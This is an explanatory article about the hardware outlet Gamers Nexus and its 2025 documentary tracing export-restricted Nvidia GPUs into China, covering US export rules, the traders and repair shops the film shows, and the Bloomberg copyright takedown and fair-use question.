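# Gamers Nexus and its 2025 investigation of GPU smuggling to China

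## The channel, its testing, and the US rules on selling GPUs to China

Gamers Nexus is an American outlet that reviews computer hardware and takes up consumers' complaints against the companies that sell it. Steve Burke founded it in 2008 and still runs it. In August 2025 it published a documentary of about three and a half hours on how Nvidia chips that US rules bar from sale to China still get there. YouTube removed the film within days, after a copyright claim by the news company Bloomberg, and later restored it.

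A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip built to draw the images in a video game. This requires much the same small calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side. The same design suits AI, because training and running a model also requires huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions. Nvidia sells gaming cards for home computers, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and data-centre accelerators for servers, such as the A100 and H100. Both kinds have their own memory (called VRAM on a graphics card), which limits the size of the AI model they can run.

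Burke told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the idea came from a Reuters story about a black market in GPUs. The team left it alone for a couple of years, until the policy changes of 2025 and Nvidia's insistence that smuggling was not happening, which Burke took almost as an invitation. He also wanted to reuse the method of a three-hour film the channel had made about US tariffs earlier that year, for which the team flew out to hardware companies and ran their answers mostly unedited. Burke had long told viewers that he kept politics out of hardware news, but by 2025 he thought keeping the two apart was becoming "almost irresponsible" because Nvidia was so entangled with governments.

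### History, staff and money

Gamers Nexus began as a website of written articles. Burke added a YouTube channel in 2009, and video became the main business around 2018, though the site still carries written versions. In August 2025, Burke said Gamers Nexus had roughly two and a half million YouTube subscribers, a core team of four, and eight or nine people working on a given day. On its recruitment page, *Working At GamersNexus*, the company encourages each of them to become the in-house expert on at least one category of component.

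Gamers Nexus gets the largest share of its income from viewers, through the subscription site Patreon and its own store, which sells tools and work mats for people who build PCs. Burke listed YouTube's automatic adverts next, as a fairly small sum, and adverts sold directly to manufacturers last. Some of the companies the channel reviews therefore also buy adverts from it. The GPU film carried none of their adverts.

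In February 2025 Burke opened a second channel, GNCA, for consumer advocacy. Notebookcheck's *GNCA* describes its first video, about returns fraud at Amazon. The team had ordered a new 1,000-watt power supply and received a used, weaker one of another brand in the right box, although Amazon's own system had flagged the parcel's weight as wrong. Burke opened the second channel partly because of how YouTube recommends videos. He told ChinaTalk that when a viewer subscribes for the investigations and skips the processor reviews, YouTube treats the skipping as a sign of lost interest. The division between the channels is not strict. A piece on Nvidia's partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir went to GNCA because, as Gamers Nexus told its subscribers, it "gets into some heavy topics", while the GPU film went on the main channel.

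### How it tests hardware

To compare computer parts in its reviews, Gamers Nexus swaps the part under review, keeps the rest of the computer, the game and its settings the same, and averages several runs of the same scene. The result is usually a frame rate, the number of images the computer produces per second.

An average frame rate can hide brief freezes, which are what players notice most. Suppose one computer produces 1,000 frames in ten seconds, taking exactly 10 milliseconds for each. A second computer also produces 1,000 frames in ten seconds, but 990 of them take 9 milliseconds each, nine take 90 milliseconds each, and one takes 280. Both average 100 frames per second, but the second visibly freezes several times, once for more than a quarter of a second.

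For this reason the channel also reports frame times (the time the computer takes over each image) and two figures that it calls the 1% low and the 0.1% low. These are averages over the slowest 1% and the slowest 0.1% of frames, expressed as frame rates. On the first computer both are 100. On the second, the ten slowest frames average 109 milliseconds, a 1% low of about 9 frames per second, and the single slowest gives a 0.1% low of under 4. Some testers use percentiles instead, and here the choice matters: the 990th of the 1,000 frames, in order of slowness, still took only 9 milliseconds, so a 99th-percentile figure would show 111 frames per second and no stutter at all. (The example is built to bring this out. Real results are rarely so clean.)

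The channel adopted the two lows in 2014. In October 2025, two months after the film, it added a measure for stutter that even frame times miss. Burke, Lathan and Thang (2025) call it animation error. Each frame shows the game world at some instant. If the world has moved on by 8 milliseconds since the last frame, the new frame should appear 8 milliseconds after the last one. The error for a frame is the game time that has passed since the previous frame, minus the real time that has passed on display:

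animation error = (animation time of this frame − animation time of the previous frame) − time between the two on display

If a game displays a new image every 16.67 milliseconds, and one image shows the game world only 8.33 milliseconds further on, that image's error is −8.33 milliseconds. If the next image shows the world 33.33 milliseconds further on, its error is +16.67 milliseconds. A moving object would appear to slow down and then jump, even if the frame-time chart were flat.

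To produce the effect on purpose, Burke and colleagues ran the Far Cry 5 benchmark on one GTX 1080 Ti card, then on two linked to take turns drawing frames. The pair had a higher average frame rate, and its lows did not drop dramatically, but its animation error averaged 2.31 milliseconds per frame, against 0.13 for the single card. A second test compared two cards five product generations apart but close in speed. In Borderlands 2, an old GTX 980 averaged 101 frames per second and a new RTX 5080 averaged 95, though the settings for physics effects differed. Animation error was 11.9% of frame time on the old card and 1.8% on the new one, so the old card probably gave the worse experience despite its higher average frame rate.

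Burke and colleagues present this measure as exploratory, and they do not yet know how large an error counts as bad. The idea and much of the software come from Tom Petersen, an engineer at Intel, which also makes GPUs. The measure fails for "generated" frames, which the graphics card interpolates between those the game has drawn, because they correspond to no instant in the game. The channel and Nvidia were already quarreling over generated frames.

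### Complaints against companies, and one against the channel

That quarrel became public in May 2025. Nvidia's newest cards could insert up to three generated frames after each frame the game drew, which multiplies the reported frame rate. Burke said in a video that Nvidia's representatives had pressed him for months to include such results in his reviews, and had implied that interviews with the company's engineers depended on it. He refused, arguing that a chart mixing generated frames with ordinary ones would mislead buyers. His evidence was largely his own account of his dealings with the company. The outlet was thus in open dispute with Nvidia three months before it released a film about Nvidia's chips.

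Its earlier cases mostly started with a purchase. In early 2022 the retailer Newegg refused to refund Burke for an open-box motherboard, priced at about $500, that he had returned unused, and blamed him for damage to the processor socket. When he got the board back, the team found a label showing that Newegg had earlier sent it to the manufacturer, Gigabyte, with the same damage, declined to pay for the repair, and then put it on sale. Newegg refunded Burke after he complained publicly. Its executives then gave an on-camera interview, and the company loosened its returns policy for open-box motherboards and processors.

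The ASUS case of May 2024 was similar. The team sent in a handheld games console under warranty for a faulty joystick. ASUS asked for nearly $200 to repair a small mark on the casing and warned that it might return the device disassembled if the team didn't pay. Burke published the correspondence. ASUS apologised for what it called confusing communication, changed how it quotes for cosmetic damage, and offered to review past customers' charges.

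In August 2023 Burke accused another reviewer, Linus Media Group, of publishing careless test data because it produced videos too fast. The Canadian company runs the much larger YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips. Burke showed the company's own charts and corrections side by side. His most damaging criticism concerned Billet Labs, a small start-up that had lent the company a prototype cooling block. Linus Media Group tested the block on a graphics card that the block did not fit, gave it a bad review, and then auctioned it for charity after agreeing to return it.

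Linus Sebastian, the founder of Linus Media Group, replied that Burke should have asked for comment before publishing, and that the company had already agreed to compensate Billet. Burke essentially answered that the video dealt with material the company had published, and that a warning would have let it get its own version out first. His first point holds for the test data, which anyone could check, but is weaker for Billet, because the facts were in private emails. Billet said it had received no offer before the video came out. A call beforehand might have revealed that sooner, or might have prompted the offer, as Burke feared. Linus Media Group stopped production for about a week, apologised, and promised slower and better-checked work.

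The case that went furthest involved NZXT, which makes PC cases and prebuilt gaming computers. In 2024 it began renting out computers under the name Flex, for $59 to $169 a month according to Ars Technica's *NZXT agrees to let customers keep their rental PCs in class-action settlement* (2026). That November, Burke called the programme a predatory scam. He alleged that NZXT changed the parts inside a model without changing its name or advertised performance, and that its promotion reached children. NZXT had advertised on the channel, and Burke cancelled the contract.

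NZXT's chief executive publicly responded to the complaints about parts and about "rent-to-own" advertising. Three customers still sued in August 2025, according to Insider Gaming's *NZXT To Pay $3.45 Million Settlement Over PC Rental Program*. They sued under the US racketeering statute and alleged, among other things, that influencers had hinted at eventual ownership when the contract was an open-ended lease, and that Fragile, NZXT's billing partner, had sent collectors after debts that had already been paid.

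Tom's Hardware's *NZXT to cough up $3.45 million over 'predatory' Flex PC rental scheme* (2026) notes that the court filings drew heavily on the Gamers Nexus investigation. The April 2026 settlement covers 19,322 customers. It sets aside about $923,000 to cancel up to $5,000 of debt per person and $1.21 million to give computers to people who had rented for at least two years believing they were buying. The judge's final approval was due no earlier than September 2026. Action News Jax reported that the two companies admit no wrongdoing. Because the case never went to trial, no court has ruled on the accusations.

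### The export rules up to August 2025

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries without a government licence. The US controls on GPUs began in August 2022. According to a timeline Burke and Benson compiled to accompany the film, the US government told Nvidia on 26 August that it could no longer ship the A100 and H100 to China, including Hong Kong, without a licence. Nvidia warned investors that up to $400 million of expected sales that quarter were in doubt. In October the Commerce Department turned the instruction into a general rule.

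That first rule applied only to chips that were powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because large AI models run on many chips at once. Nvidia slowed the connection on its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and judged chips by processing power alone. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as the RTX 4090, a gaming card that had been exempt because it has no fast link to other cards.

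The department's measure is called total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × (peak multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

Chip makers already count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice the score is the peak rate on the specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without the bit length, the maker's choice of number format would change the score. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

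Nvidia's specifications for the RTX 4090 give a peak of 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplied by 16, that is 5,285, or 10% over the threshold of 4,800. In December 2023 Nvidia brought out the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11% fewer arithmetic units, which brings the score down to 4,707. The same calculation for other chips, again from Nvidia's specifications, gives the following:

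| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

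For a gaming card, a score of 4,800 is the only threshold. Data-centre chips also face lower thresholds that depend on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The department justified the density limit by saying it "prevents the workaround" of buying many smaller chips that together equal a restricted one. More generally, it described the 2023 changes as closing loopholes in controls on chips "critical for military advantage".

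Burke finds the formula crude. He described it to ChinaTalk as taking the number from the brochure, multiplying it by the bit length, and adjusting until the right products came out restricted. As a reviewer, he would first look at how long a chip takes to finish a real task, then at memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor), and only then at peak operations. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this view. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the 2023 rule, has less than half the RTX 4090's score but four times its memory and bandwidth. Memory often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a trained large model. Similarly, the 11% cut to the RTX 4090D reduced its speed in demanding games by only about 5%, according to Nvidia.

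However, an exporter can calculate a card's theoretical peak performance from a data sheet before shipping it, while a benchmark result depends on the software and on who runs it. Burke also said that the formula stopped working with the next generation of cards, but this is hard to follow because the RTX 5090 is well over the limit. He acknowledged that a rule achieves some of what the US government wants even if it only makes a Chinese user wait two days for a result instead of one.

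By the time Burke spoke, the government had also begun to regulate memory outside the formula. In December 2024 it restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI accelerators use. On April 9, 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or its connection speed, would need a licence. So Burke's objection is sound about the formula but less so about the rules as a whole.

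The H20 decision did not last. On the day of that letter, the US broadcaster NPR had reported that the administration was dropping its plan to restrict the chip, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. Six days later Nvidia disclosed the new requirement and said it expected charges of $5.5 billion. On July 14 it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. On August 10 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for the licences. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

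Despite these reversals, exporting the H100 or the RTX 5090 to China still required a US licence in August 2025. That requirement applies to exporters, however, and China has no law against importing the chips, so traders in Shenzhen can sell them openly. One trader Burke met there had to ask him whether the RTX 5090 was banned.

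## How the documentary follows restricted GPUs into China

Burke found his first source, Vinci Chow, in the Reuters story that prompted Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*. Chow builds servers for the economics department at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Burke emailed him, and Chow couldn't reveal his suppliers but told Burke where to look. Burke then searched the wholesale site Alibaba for restricted GPUs and found them everywhere. He told the sellers he wanted to make a video and would buy a card if he had to. Many were confused, he told ChinaTalk, but two middlemen agreed because they were curious how Western media work. Burke divided the trade into roles and looked for one person in each. Most of the people he met led him to someone else.

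Burke had tried out the format that spring in the tariff film. Computer-parts makers had already warned him of price rises, and on the day the tariffs were imposed he began calling everyone he knew in the industry. Some companies faced tariffs of up to 170%. Hyte, which makes computer cases and coolers, halted its US shipments and turned to Germany and England. Burke concluded that asking questions without arguing with the answers worked best. That approach is fairly safe when a company describes its own costs, but riskier with GPU traders, most of whom know only the people they buy from and sell to.

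For the GPU film, Burke and Tannen Williams spent two weeks in China and one in Taiwan. Colleagues had spent about a month teaching Williams, a writer, to use a camera. The pair recorded over 12 hours of interviews, and Ben Benson, the main researcher, compiled more than 400 pages of notes. The team's summary for the Online Journalism Awards lists Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Huizhou, Zhengzhou, Taipei and Kaohsiung as stops. Travel cost about $15,000, not counting wages.

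Viewers funded the documentary by buying bundles of shirts, glasses and bonus videos for $55 to $300. On a fundraising page with the same title as the film, Gamers Nexus promised to leave out adverts sold directly to hardware companies if sales reached $50,000. If sales reached $300,000, backers would get the film on a USB stick in case anyone took it offline. Burke says in the film that the team met the USB goal, so sales had apparently passed $300,000 by then. That figure includes the cost of the goods, so it is not the film's budget.

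### The buyer in the United States

The film starts with users in Hong Kong and works back to the source, but the trade is easier to follow from the source. It begins with a Chinese citizen in the United States whom Burke calls "the plug". He drives around the country buying used RTX 4090s that people advertise online, and resells them to companies in China and Hong Kong. A viewer who had met him in Arizona contacted the channel when the film was nearly finished, which delayed it by 12 to 16 hours.

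The plug told the team by text message that he pays a flat $2,000 per card and makes just under $300 on each, before petrol, hotels and his own time. A buyer in Hong Kong had recently cheated him out of $5,500. He didn't want RTX 5090s, because so many had reached China that he would lose money on them.

Burke never met him. The film shows the man's car, a Prius with a test bench for graphics cards that runs off a large battery. That supports his story about buying cards, but the only evidence that he exported them is his own account. Burke told ChinaTalk that the man was the only source he was pretty sure was breaking the law.

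Several people in Asia described how cards cross borders in small numbers, which one Chinese phrase calls "ants moving house". Chow had heard of students carrying cards home from American shops. A Hong Kong shop assistant said that RTX 5090s usually came from Australia and Taiwan, but did not know how mainland suppliers got theirs. Nobody filmed a card crossing a border, and Burke does not connect the plug to any of the traders he met in China. Gamers Nexus calls the film a start-to-finish record of a smuggling pipeline, and it does show the roles from start to finish, but it does not follow any single card all the way through.

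### The middlemen

The night before the team left Hong Kong, a Shenzhen trading company messaged Burke that a batch of GPUs had reached its Hong Kong warehouse. It offered him an RTX 5090 if he wired the money immediately. He sent $3,289 and picked up the card at the company's office. The average US price at the time was about $3,050, so he paid roughly 8% more.

The staff let him record the conversation as long as he didn't show any faces or name them or the company. They sold mostly in volume to other traders and knew few smugglers or end users. They also offered an RTX Pro 6000, a restricted workstation card with 96 GB of VRAM, for about $8,600, close to the $8,500 Gamers Nexus had just paid for one in the US.

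*Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* (Law, 2025) cites the purchase when questioning whether the ban works. The purchase does show that a foreigner with a camera could get a restricted card within days at close to the American price. But it was one gaming card, and Gamers Nexus calls it "smuggled" based on what the seller said about the Hong Kong warehouse. Factories in China assemble many RTX 5090s, so the card's earlier route is unknown.

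Burke's other main middleman, Vincent, runs a one-man trading company near Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district. He used to have a shop in one of the malls there. Now he takes orders online, walks across the street to buy the card, and ships it, so he ties up almost no money in stock. He deals mostly in RTX 4090s, and a fairly large share of his customers are outside China, so some of the cards he sells may have been brought into China in violation of US law and then shipped out again.

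Vincent introduced the team to a friend who sells GPUs and Bitcoin-mining machines. She wouldn't tell them her prices at first, because she thought they were his customers and didn't want to reveal his margin. The team learned from traders like these where the stock was, and went looking for it on the upper floors of the market buildings. They filmed tall stacks of cartons until people there told them to stop. The team said they were making a travel vlog. Burke estimated that each carton should hold five or six cards. This is the film's best footage of GPUs in bulk, but Burke saw only a couple of cartons of RTX 5090s and acknowledged that many of the other cards were legal.

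### The users

Chow's cluster has 50 or 60 GPUs. About 30 are A100-class, and the rest are gaming cards, some of which he keeps for undergraduates. Demand grew quickly once researchers could give a language model the large amounts of text that junior assistants used to read. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves Hong Kong, so the university has to run models on its own machines. DeepSeek's R1, a large model, would take up about half of his best GPUs.

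Chow told Burke that the A100s were "legally obtained" for less than $10,000 each, shortly before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. An ageing A100 now costs almost twice that. Chow therefore knows the market well, but most of the accelerators he describes in his own racks date from before the shortage, and the film does not clearly show anyone using a GPU smuggled in later.

Burke showed Chow a supplier's quote of 213,000 yuan, or $29,700, for an H200, the H100's successor with more memory, and Chow thought it was about right. Chow says some suppliers hold perhaps a dozen GPUs, and larger orders require a deposit and a wait. Suppliers will replace a faulty single card, but they can't really guarantee repairs on a complete server with eight linked GPUs, which is also much harder to bring into China. Several suppliers had suggested that he leave such a server in Southeast Asia and use it remotely.

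Chow thinks the controls do work against very large clusters. Another Hong Kong university bought a system of about 400 H800s just before the rules changed, and he doesn't believe his own could do that now, even with the money. An order of that size would probably involve Nvidia directly. Burke's purchase makes the controls look less effective, but both accounts can be true, since a buyer who needs one or two GPUs pays somewhat more, while one who needs thousands may not find them at all.

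### The repair shop

A linguistics researcher at Chow's university explained that a slow GPU only means waiting another day or two, but with too little memory the model doesn't run at all. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, needs 40 GB for the parameters alone. They don't fit on an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, but would fit on a 48 GB card and leave 8 GB for working data. Nvidia doesn't make a 48 GB RTX 4090, so repair shops build them.

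The team took a train for almost six hours to see this done in Zhengzhou, at a shop whose owner is well known on the Chinese video site Bilibili. The shop tests about 50 cards a day. The owner agreed to rebuild an RTX 4090 that still worked but had been repaired six times and would probably fail again. His staff heated the old board until the GPU and memory chips came off, applied fresh solder to the chips, and mounted them on a new board with room for twice as much memory. They then filled the empty places with new memory chips. The card started on the first try, about two hours after they began.

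The film documents this link best because Williams recorded the work from start to finish. The shop put its success rate at about 99%. Customers order 10 or 20 of these cards at a time for AI work, and the price is a little over 20,000 yuan, or $2,800.

The price is also a rough check on the plug's story. He pays $2,000 and makes just under $300, so his buyer in Hong Kong pays about $2,300. If both men's figures are right, about $500 is left for the other traders, the new board, the extra memory and the labour. That is tight but possible, and it fits his complaint that margins are slim.

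The owner told Burke that customers bring him the cards and that he doesn't buy them. He has no part in smuggling, and repairs are most of his business. While editing, Burke realised that the repairs matter too. The GPU itself rarely dies, and cards usually fail because of a part that costs a few cents. A shop that can replace that part, or move the GPU to a new board, keeps a restricted chip in use for years, so China needs fewer new ones.

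### The servers in Taiwan

All of this trade is in gaming cards or single accelerators. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Burke for ChinaTalk, pointed out that people in Washington worry more about accelerators and full racks of servers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that nobody could smuggle those. Burke and Benson quote him telling Bloomberg in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. Grace Blackwell combines Nvidia's Grace processors with its newest generation of GPUs.

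Burke replies that such a system will fit in a crate. His evidence comes from Taiwan, where the team was mostly working on other stories. It visited a firm that tests servers for other companies and then forwards them. Burke told Schneider that Grace Blackwell systems were "just sitting there" and that he asked where they were going. The person who answered said they would go to a company in China that had hired the firm to test them, and seemed to find this ordinary.

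The firm did not let the team film, so the documentary shows unrelated footage for this episode. Burke describes the servers only as export-controlled and does not name the model or the firm. He adds that a company doing business in Singapore knew of similar arrangements, in which testing or data services are the stated reason for the stop.

This is the film-makers' main first-hand evidence of trade at data-centre scale. Burke saw the machines and has enough experience to know what they were, but he has only the firm's word that they were going to China. He gives no quantity or customer, and "system" could mean one server or a full rack. The account is fairly credible because the firm had no obvious reason to invent something that could get it into trouble, but nobody outside the team can check it. It is also hard to reconcile with Chow's experience that complete servers are very hard to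 get, though perhaps a large Chinese company can get them more easily than a university department.

### Assembly in China and the ordinary market

Some restricted GPUs may never have to enter China, because they are already there. Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, but Chinese factories supply most of the other parts and assemble many of the finished products. Burke told ChinaTalk that this is true of many RTX 5090s and much of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. He wasn't sure about Grace Blackwell. Catching smugglers in California or Singapore doesn't stop cards from being smuggled out of a Chinese factory, because those cards don't pass through American customs.

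Vincent's cousin, who sells electronic components, pointed to this route for the RTX 5090. So did a hardware reviewer in Huizhou who goes by Five and knows the factories that make coolers. According to Gamers Nexus, Nvidia tracks the GPUs it sells to card makers but does not necessarily track where the finished cards go. The team learned how card factories work from Yeston, a card maker that doesn't produce the RTX 5090 and took no part in the black-market research. Yeston's production line shows how a card could disappear, but it isn't evidence that any did.

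Factory rejects are another possible source. A factory the film does not name told the team that chips from boards Nvidia had rejected sometimes stay in China, where people salvage the GPU and memory and scrap the rest. One of Chow's A100s may be an example. Someone converted it from a server module into an ordinary card, and one of its connections to other GPUs doesn't work. He guesses that it failed inspection and that somebody rebuilt it from spare parts. He got it at a discount, and the fault makes no difference to anyone using a single GPU.

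The traders are breaking no Chinese law and see nothing shady in what they do. Burke later summed up the view in China as "just the market". When he asked Vincent whether the Chinese government cared, Vincent essentially answered that it was none of China's business. Hong Kong is a free port with no import tax on GPUs. Chow's suppliers ship to the university like any other vendor, and he assumes he could sue one in a local court if it kept his deposit and delivered nothing. In a Hong Kong mall, Chow showed Burke an RTX 5090 labelled "parallel import", which means it had not come through the official distributor.

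### "One eye open, one eye closed"

Burke asked nearly everyone whether Nvidia knew about the trade and wanted to stop it. By Schneider's count, four or five answered with the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye and close the other", which means to turn a blind eye. The staff of the Shenzhen trading company said that Nvidia knew but didn't want to know. Chow said he would be really surprised if Nvidia didn't know, given how expensive the products are. Gamers Nexus sold a T-shirt with the idiom on it to help fund the film.

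The repeated phrase does not show that several people independently reached the same conclusion, because it is a stock expression and Burke asked everyone much the same question. None of them described an instruction from Nvidia or a conversation with the company about smuggling. Five of them had also fallen out with Nvidia over product reviews, as Burke had.

Burke adds his own evidence in the last part of the film, where he does most of the talking. Hong Kong customs had publicly reported finding 70 GPUs in a van with 280 kg of undeclared live lobsters. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia says customers centralise their invoices there and almost always have the goods sent elsewhere. Burke also argues that Nvidia would eventually notice if the serial number of a supposedly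 scrapped board turned up in use.

This makes it hard to believe that Nvidia was unaware of smuggling in general. The stronger charge is that it knows which partners let GPUs into China and tolerates it because the sales are profitable. The film supports that charge with a motive and the opinions of people in the trade, but no document or witness from inside the company. The billing figures fit Nvidia's explanation as well as Burke's suspicion, and he does not show that anyone at Nvidia traced a rejected board and took no action. At the Zhengzhou repair shop, he heard that Nvidia sometimes uses its cards' built-in software to block modifications, so it does not ignore everything that happens to its products in China.

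## Bloomberg's copyright claim and the film's removal from YouTube

Gamers Nexus published the film on August 17, 2025. By August 21, YouTube had removed it because Bloomberg had sent a copyright takedown notice. The notice concerned a clip the film had taken from Bloomberg's coverage, in which President Trump talked about Nvidia's H20 chip.

Burke announced the removal that Thursday. He made a day trip to Bloomberg's New York office to ask for an explanation. By his account, a security guard told him that Bloomberg's legal team had reviewed the claim and would talk only to his lawyers. Nobody from the legal or press office met him. Gamers Nexus told its subscribers that a rank-and-file Bloomberg employee thought the clip was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed use of copyrighted material.

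Gamers Nexus' lawyers sent Bloomberg a demand letter and filed a counter-notification with YouTube. A counter-notification is the uploader's formal reply to a copyright claim, after which the platform restores the material unless the claimant sues. YouTube accepted the filing, and the film returned to its original URL in early September.

### The disputed minute

Most accounts put the clip of Trump at 75 seconds, but Bloomberg's claim covered a one-minute passage, from 22:15 to 23:15. In a timestamped transcript of the film, Trump speaks from about 21:40 until just before 23:00, so the unbroken clip lasts about 75 seconds. Bloomberg's minute starts partway through the clip and includes roughly 40 seconds of Trump, followed by some of Burke's narration. Gamers Nexus called this "especially bizarre", since it had recorded that narration in its own studio, over screenshots of websites.

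The timestamps look careless, but most of the minute was the disputed footage, so the mistake doesn't make the whole claim false. The film also returns to Trump twice, for one sentence shortly after the clip and for about 40 seconds on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about 24:25. If all of this came from the same Bloomberg footage, the film used about two minutes of it.

### How a takedown works

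The takedown procedure comes from section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A platform can be liable when its users post infringing material, but section 512 shields it from damages (a "safe harbour") if, among other things, it promptly removes the material after receiving a valid notice.

The sender of the notice must identify the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material, give contact details, and sign. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law permits the use. The penalty of perjury covers only the statement that the sender is authorised to act for the owner. No judge reviews the notice, and the sender doesn't have to prove anything at this stage.

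YouTube could have refused to remove the film, but it would have risked having to pay damages to defend somebody else's work. The technology-policy site Techdirt argues that a platform in this position has "really no choice at all".

This kind of removal also puts a copyright strike on the channel. YouTube can terminate a channel that collects three strikes within 90 days, according to manhkbrady's *GamersNexus faces strike after Nvidia AI GPU smuggling exposé*. A single strike normally expires after 90 days if the uploader completes a short online copyright course. Bloomberg's strike alone therefore didn't endanger Gamers Nexus, but two more from anyone within those 90 days could have ended the channel.

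Most copyright claims on YouTube are much milder than Bloomberg's. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) reports that 98% of claims in the first half of 2022 came through Content ID, an automated matching system for large rights holders. After a Content ID match, the rights holder can leave the video up and collect its advertising money. Bloomberg's notice took down all 209 minutes of the film over a clip of about one minute. Removals like this may be why criticism of manual tools was nearly twice as common as criticism of automated ones in the paper's sample of 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement.

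To have a video restored, the uploader must swear to more than the claimant did. In a counter-notification, the uploader must state under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the platform removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification. They must also give their name and address and agree to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* counts overlooking fair use as a mistake.

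According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, YouTube forwards a counter-notification to the claimant if it meets the legal requirements and clearly explains the uploader's right to use the content. YouTube does not decide who is right. Woznicki (2025) therefore overstates what accepting a counter-notification means when he writes, in *A video about the black market for Nvidia graphics cards*, that YouTube admitted the strike was unjustified.

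The claimant then has 10 US business days to show that it has taken legal action. Under section 512(g), the platform keeps its protection if it restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notification, unless the claimant reports a lawsuit first. Gamers Nexus' *YouTube's Systematic Punishment* puts the wait at exactly 10 business days after YouTube accepted the counter-notification. YouTube therefore restored the film about as early as it could without risking its protection, and the statute caused most of the delay.

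The exact day of the film's return is uncertain. In a post that seems to date from Monday, September 1, Gamers Nexus expected the film back that Friday or the following Monday, depending on which day YouTube counted as the first. Excluding Labor Day, the tenth business day after August 21 was Friday, September 5, and the tenth after August 22 was Monday, September 8. The film was probably offline for 15 to 18 days.

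### Whether the clip was fair use

Bloomberg does not appear to have explained its claim in public. The closest available account of its position comes from a poster in *Gamers Nexus investigating Chinese GPU black market*, a thread on the AnandTech hardware forum, who wrote, without giving a source, that Bloomberg was arguing that Gamers Nexus should have licensed the footage. This is the obvious argument, since news companies sell footage to one another and a film-maker who wants a clip of a public event normally pays for it.

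A US court would weigh four factors, beginning with the purpose of the use. The copyright statute lists comment and news reporting among its examples of fair use, and the film does comment on the clip. In the clip, Trump says that the H20 is obsolete, and that he asked Nvidia for 20% of the sales and settled for 15%. Burke then tells viewers that the headlines might make them think the whole ban is over, and explains that the deal covers only the H20 and one chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. A few minutes later he disputes the word "obsolete".

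However, the film plays the 75 seconds straight through, and Burke comments on what Trump said rather than on Bloomberg's recording of it. That distinction has mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, which focused on whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. Bloomberg and Gamers Nexus were both telling an audience what the president had said. The film also made money from YouTube adverts and goods sold alongside it.

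One of Bloomberg's own court victories helps Gamers Nexus. *A Critic Uses the DMCA to Avoid Criticism*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites Swatch v. Bloomberg, a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court in New York let Bloomberg publish an entire confidential call between the watchmaker Swatch and financial analysts. The judges accepted that reporting news accurately can require copying the original without changing it.

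The nature of the copyrighted work also favours Gamers Nexus, because the footage is factual and was already public. Bloomberg cannot own the president's words, only a recording of them. It may not own this recording either, because broadcasters at the White House often share footage from a single "pool" camera.

On the amount used, Gamers Nexus argued that the clip was only about 0.5% of its film, but the statutory test is the clip's share of the work it came from. The 75-second clip would be a very small part of a full press conference, but it could be most of a short video that Bloomberg had cut from one.

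The effect on the market is where the licensing argument belongs. Nobody would sit through a three-and-a-half-hour film about smuggling as a substitute for Bloomberg's coverage of a press conference. But Bloomberg could say that it lost a licence fee. Every fair use costs the owner a possible fee, so courts generally count the loss only where a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. For news footage, one does exist. In 1997 another federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had allowed the television station KCAL to broadcast a news agency's footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots without a licence. That footage was valuable because few people had anything like it, whereas plenty of cameras record a president's press conference. The White House also publishes recordings of its own, so a licence for this particular clip was probably worth little. (For the same reason, Gamers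 Nexus could probably have avoided the dispute by using a different recording.)

The clip was probably fair use because it was short and factual, the film discussed it directly, and it did little harm to Bloomberg's business. The same forum poster reported that Leonard French, a copyright lawyer who makes videos about such cases, thought the film held up on all four fair-use factors. Schneider, who isn't a lawyer, said in *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that the film had "zero business getting struck". But the outcome of a trial would have been uncertain. The law professor Victoria Schwartz, speaking about Nintendo's takedowns in remarks collected in Pepperdine Caruso School of Law's *Professor Victoria Schwartz Quoted*, said it is hard to know how the fair-use test would turn out in court.

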